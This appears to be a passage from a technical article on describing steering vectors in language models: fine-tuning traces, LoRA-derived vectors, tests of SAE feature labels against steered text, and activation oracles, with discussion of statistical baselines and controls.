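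For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the base model, which had no chat training, in the subtraction instead of the original chat model. The resulting vectors contained the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent still did about as well as before, because the theme was strong enough to stand out from everything else the model had learned.

Training on more varied data made the vectors much harder to read. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. This may be partly because the models learned the false facts less well, which was most noticeable in a small Llama model. But mixing ordinary chats into the training of bad-advice models also weakened the traces, even though the bad behavior largely remained.

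Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind in three pairs of base and chat models. Three vision-language models, trained to interpret medical, food and satellite images, fell in between. For these, the agent with no prompts of its own clearly beat the agent that had ordinary answers and 50 prompts. Allowing the first agent five prompts removed most of its advantage. It often mentioned the right subject after seeing the vector's tokens and steered text, but then pursued unhelpful questions. For example, it described an imaginary image, asked both models to describe that image, and got similar answers. A few follow-up questions can apparently lead the agent to replace a correct description with a worse one, so it is sensible to keep the first description as a candidate.

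Most everyday vectors are probably more like the mixed-data models than the cat-loving one. If a theme appears in 80% of steered answers and almost no unsteered ones, then in a batch of 20 pairs it will appear in about 16 steered answers and no unsteered ones. The closing question would appear in six steered answers and four unsteered ones. An agent's success with a difference as large as the first is weak evidence that it can detect one as small as the second.

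### Describing vectors that nobody designed

The fine-tuned models had a known purpose, which served as the correct answer for grading. In another experiment, a researcher looked for steering vectors in the chat model Qwen1.5-14B without specifying any behavior. The experiment used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. The researcher trained 20 of them to make the model's answers differ from the original's. A second training term favored confident predictions, because the model otherwise produced gibberish. The prompts were informal, such as a conversation between drunk friends at three in the morning.

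The researcher turned an adapter into a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations with and without the adapter at each layer. This average may not capture everything the adapter does, because an adapter's effect can vary with the text, while the added vector is constant. It was therefore unclear whether the vector would change the model's writing in the same way as the adapter.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the adapted model's answers to 96 new prompts with the original model's answers in six random batches, and summarized the differences in each batch, such as "more assertive" or "avoids pleasantries". The researcher then repeated the process with the vector in place of the adapter to get six more summaries. An algorithm paired each adapter summary with a different vector summary to maximize the total similarity of their embeddings. The resulting scores for the 20 vectors ranged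 from about 0.71 to 0.86.

#### What a similarity of 0.8 means

We can't tell whether these scores are high, because we don't know what two sets of unrelated summaries would score. The same model wrote all of the summaries in the same style, and each one described how chat answers differed from a baseline. Such texts tend to have similar embeddings whatever differences they describe. Choosing the best pairing raises the score further. Suppose unrelated summaries have an average similarity of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of the 720 possible pairings would then average about 0.74, which is within the reported range.

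One case suggests that the scores are hard to interpret. An adapter's most obvious effect was to make the model brash and rude almost everywhere, but its vector could not reproduce this. The vector still scored 0.80, which is above the middle of the range.

The existing summaries could provide the missing baseline. Comparing each adapter's summaries with those of the 19 vectors from other adapters would give 380 mismatched scores. If these also lay between 0.71 and 0.86, a score in that range would not show that the summaries match a particular vector. If each adapter's own vector nearly always scored highest, the summaries would capture something specific to it, even if all the scores were close together. By chance, its own vector would score highest one time in 20.

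Even a good result of this kind would show only that the descriptions agree. If Gemini tended to call any informal answer "more assertive", it could give the same wrong description of the adapter and the vector.

#### A real vector that adds questions

The researcher regarded five of the 20 vectors as close matches to their adapters and tested three of them further. One of the three, a real counterpart of the vector in the running example, was described as adding follow-up questions. With this vector, the model's answers contained more question marks than unsteered answers at strength 1, and the number rose with steering strength. At strength 7, however, the model sometimes rambled through a stream of questions without using question marks.

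The increase in question marks is better evidence for the description than its similarity score, because it doesn't depend on a language model's rating. But it doesn't show that the added questions came at the end of the answers or were addressed to the user. Rhetorical questions or longer answers could also add question marks, so a stricter test would count how many answers end with a question.

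Gemini described one of the other two vectors as making the model more empathetic and the other as making it more preachy. To test the first description, the researcher used 28 prompts that called for none, some or a lot of empathy, and had Gemini choose the more empathetic of the steered and unsteered answers without knowing which was which. The test for preachiness worked the same way. At moderate strengths, the results supported both descriptions. Above strength 4, the steered answers became so poor that Gemini rated them lower than the unsteered ones on the trait the vector was supposed to add. Someone who tested only at a high strength would have rejected both descriptions. Because Gemini both wrote the descriptions and judged the answers, these two tests are weaker evidence than the count of question marks.

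#### The vector that "adds a third character"

Gemini described the fourth vector as adding a third character to the conversation. When the researcher subtracted this vector instead, the model reliably wrote alliterative, poetic text, which the description of the positive direction did not suggest.

The researcher's tentative explanation is that the vector combines two directions, with one that adds a character and another, much larger, that suppresses alliteration:

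v ≈ w₁ × (character) − w₂ × (alliteration)

Adding v would then suppress alliteration, but an ordinary chat answer hardly contains any, so no reader would notice. Subtracting v reverses the sign of the second term and makes the alliteration appear. This explanation is plausible but untested. Strong steering in opposite directions can also have unrelated effects, so the poetry doesn't prove that the vector contains a separate alliteration component.

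If the explanation is right, comparing unsteered text with positively steered text would have been very unlikely to reveal this effect. Suppose 1% of unsteered answers are noticeably alliterative and steering reduces this to zero. A proposer would first have to suggest alliteration, and testing that single candidate would then take about 780 texts per side. But if subtracting the vector makes half of the answers alliterative, one batch of 20 is enough to notice it.

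The sampling plan for the running example includes negatively steered answers only for the held-out prompts, as a control. For an unlabeled vector, it would be worth generating them for the 200 discovery prompts too and showing them to the proposer in separate batches. This adds only 200 texts, and the proposer may find an effect that is hard to see in the positively steered answers.

The fifth vector and the adapter both made the model mention much more often that it was an AI. The researcher reports that this effect didn't generalize well, perhaps because the training and test prompts used the same kinds of scenarios.

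### Whether other descriptions fit the steered text

Steered text can also be used to test descriptions of a vector that came from other sources. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions from three such sources. One was the usual SAE label, based on activating passages. Another was vocabulary projection, with a language model describing the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

For the third source, the researchers ran the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature amplified. They averaged the change in each token's score over all positions, then had a language model describe the tokens whose scores changed most. This method compares the steered and unsteered model directly, but it uses token scores on existing passages instead of text the model wrote.

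These results come from the test described earlier, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge picks which of three sets of 12 steered texts fits a description. Guessing is right a third of the time, so part of each score below is luck. If the judge recognizes the right set for a share k of features and guesses for the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/3. The last column gives the k calculated from each score.

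| Source of the description | Right set chosen | Share recognized, without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 49.2% | 24% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 35% |
| Changes in token scores | 54.9% | 32% |

These results are for the same Gemma-2-2B features as the 49.2% reported earlier, and each score is uncertain by about 2 points. Descriptions based on the output did better, but the judge could match only about a third of them to the steered text without guessing. Combining evidence from activating passages and output tokens improved the score further, as it did for the study's other models.

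A good description can still score low. Some features may have had no visible effect at the strengths the researchers used, so the judge would have had to guess even with a perfect description. Features from the models' MLP layers, which make smaller changes to the activations, were harder to recognize in the steered text. The best methods scored about 45% to 50% on them, compared with about 66% for features of the full activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call this test fairly noisy, so they used thousands of features.

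A correct choice doesn't prove much about a single description either. "The text is about time" may be enough to pick a set full of dates over sets about cooking and football, even if the feature promotes only the digits of years. A description also only needs to fit a few of the 12 texts better than the alternatives. The test never involves unsteered text, so it doesn't measure how much more common a property becomes with steering.

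None of the three sources had a language model read and describe steered text, so the scores don't show whether comparing steered and unsteered answers would have done better. Adding a fourth description from such a comparison, and testing it on text from new prompts, would answer this question for the same features.

#### What the different descriptions have in common

The researchers also compared the descriptions by hand for 100 features. They used only features whose descriptions from activating passages and from vocabulary projection had both passed the tests.

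| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one example of the second kind, the feature was active on sentences about business competition, while its output tokens were about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Comparing steered and unsteered answers to everyday requests might well show that steering makes the model talk about war, but not the connection to business, because steering adds the feature whether or not the prompt is about business.

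Two descriptions of a feature may therefore disagree and both be right, because one describes when the model uses the feature without intervention and the other describes what happens when somebody forces it on. People who want to steer with the feature need the second description.

#### Effects measured on generated text

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of steering on text the model had written. For the comparison of average activations described earlier, they generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for every feature in their SAE, about 14.7 million in all.

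Their feature for months, which made the model write years, is a good example of what such a list looks like:

| Change in average activation | Label of the affected feature |
|---|---|
| 4.58 | No clear pattern, active on 45% of tokens |
| 1.38 | The number two |
| 1.31 | Space before a number |
| 0.98 | Last digit of a year |
| 0.98 | Third digit of a year in the 2000s |

Eight of the ten largest changes involve digits, so a reader could easily guess that the vector makes the model write years. The researchers chose this case because it was clear, and many other lists may be harder to interpret. In another example, steering with a feature active on "say" increased a feature active on "hello".

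The feature with the largest change is unrelated to years. A feature that is active on nearly half of all tokens can easily have a large average change, so sorting by average change favors common features. Dividing each change by its random error would help somewhat. But if most steering vectors raise the same common feature, that increase is real, and the feature will still rank near the top. Subtracting the average change produced by other vectors would remove it.

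The next step in their work bears on this. They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and trained a simple linear formula to predict them:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, ŷ is the list of predicted changes in the SAE features, and M and b are learned. Only xM depends on the vector, so b may contain much of what steering does regardless of direction. After training, predicting the effects of a new vector takes one matrix multiplication and no text. The prediction applies only to similar prompts and to steering strengths set by the same rule, under which each strength was chosen to raise the model's cross-entropy by a fixed amount.

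The researchers also used the formula in reverse, to construct vectors that raise one chosen feature and change others as little as possible. GPT-4o mini rated how well the steered text expressed the intended topic and how coherent it was, and the final score was the product of the two ratings. Across nine topics, the best scores averaged 0.36 for the constructed vectors, 0.22 for vectors from contrasting prompts and 0.13 for the features' own directions. The constructed vectors did best on seven of the nine topics.

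The difference was greatest for London, where the constructed vector scored 0.538 and the London feature's own direction scored 0.006. Neither that direction nor the one from contrasting prompts made the model mention London, even at high strengths. Vectors built from meaningless measurements could hardly have done so well, so the activation changes must contain real information about the effects of steering. However, the tested goals were topics and moods that an SAE feature already represents. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't steer toward something missing from the SAE, and there might be no suitable feature for some effects, such as a change in how answers end.

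All these measurements come from two Gemma base models continuing short openings such as "I think". Such text would probably not reveal the closing question, as with a proposer.

### Reading the vector compared with reading the text

Methods that read a vector directly are an alternative to text comparison for generating candidates. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model. A person who sees 10 relevant tokens out of 20 can usually guess the subject.

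Patchscope involves a selection step that could produce a false theme. The vector has to be inserted at some strength, and a language model chose the one, out of 30, whose tokens included the largest set of related words. A few related words could appear in one of the 30 lists by chance. As a check, the researchers also measured the share of relevant tokens for each model's average activations, without subtracting the other model's. That share was much lower, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. For an unlabeled vector, running the whole selection on some control vectors would provide a similar check.

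The better method depends partly on the layer. The researchers compared four depths in two small models and found that token lists became more informative toward the last layer, while steering was most effective in the middle layer and less effective toward the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that vocabulary projection described steering effects worse in early layers. For a vector from an early or middle layer, steered text is therefore likely to be more informative than the tokens from vocabulary projection.

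Token lists also have a limit that applies at any layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that these lists suit features that a few words can express but may fail for others, such as a feature that depends on position in the text. The closing question is one such difficult case. A question mark at the top of the list would suggest that the vector produces questions, but not where they appear in the answer.

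Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. Their answers can express more than a list of tokens can. A user can ask an oracle whether a vector relates to tone, layout or the end of an answer, and then ask follow-up questions. An oracle might also detect an effect too rare to appear in a few hundred texts.

But an oracle's answer isn't based on prompts or sampled texts, so it can't show that an effect is confined to requests for advice. The answer also doesn't depend on the steering strength, so it would miss changes like those that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found between strengths. To learn the effect of subtracting a vector, someone has to query the oracle separately, inserting the vector with its sign reversed.

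The oracle's answer can also be fluent without being based on the vector. The control, as for a proposer that always finds differences, is to insert a few dozen vectors with no known meaning, such as differences between activations at random positions, and ask the same question about each. If the oracle also describes many of these as related to asking questions, its answer about the real vector is weak evidence. If it describes only the real one that way, "The answer ends with a question to the user" is a good candidate for the test on the 500 held-out prompts.
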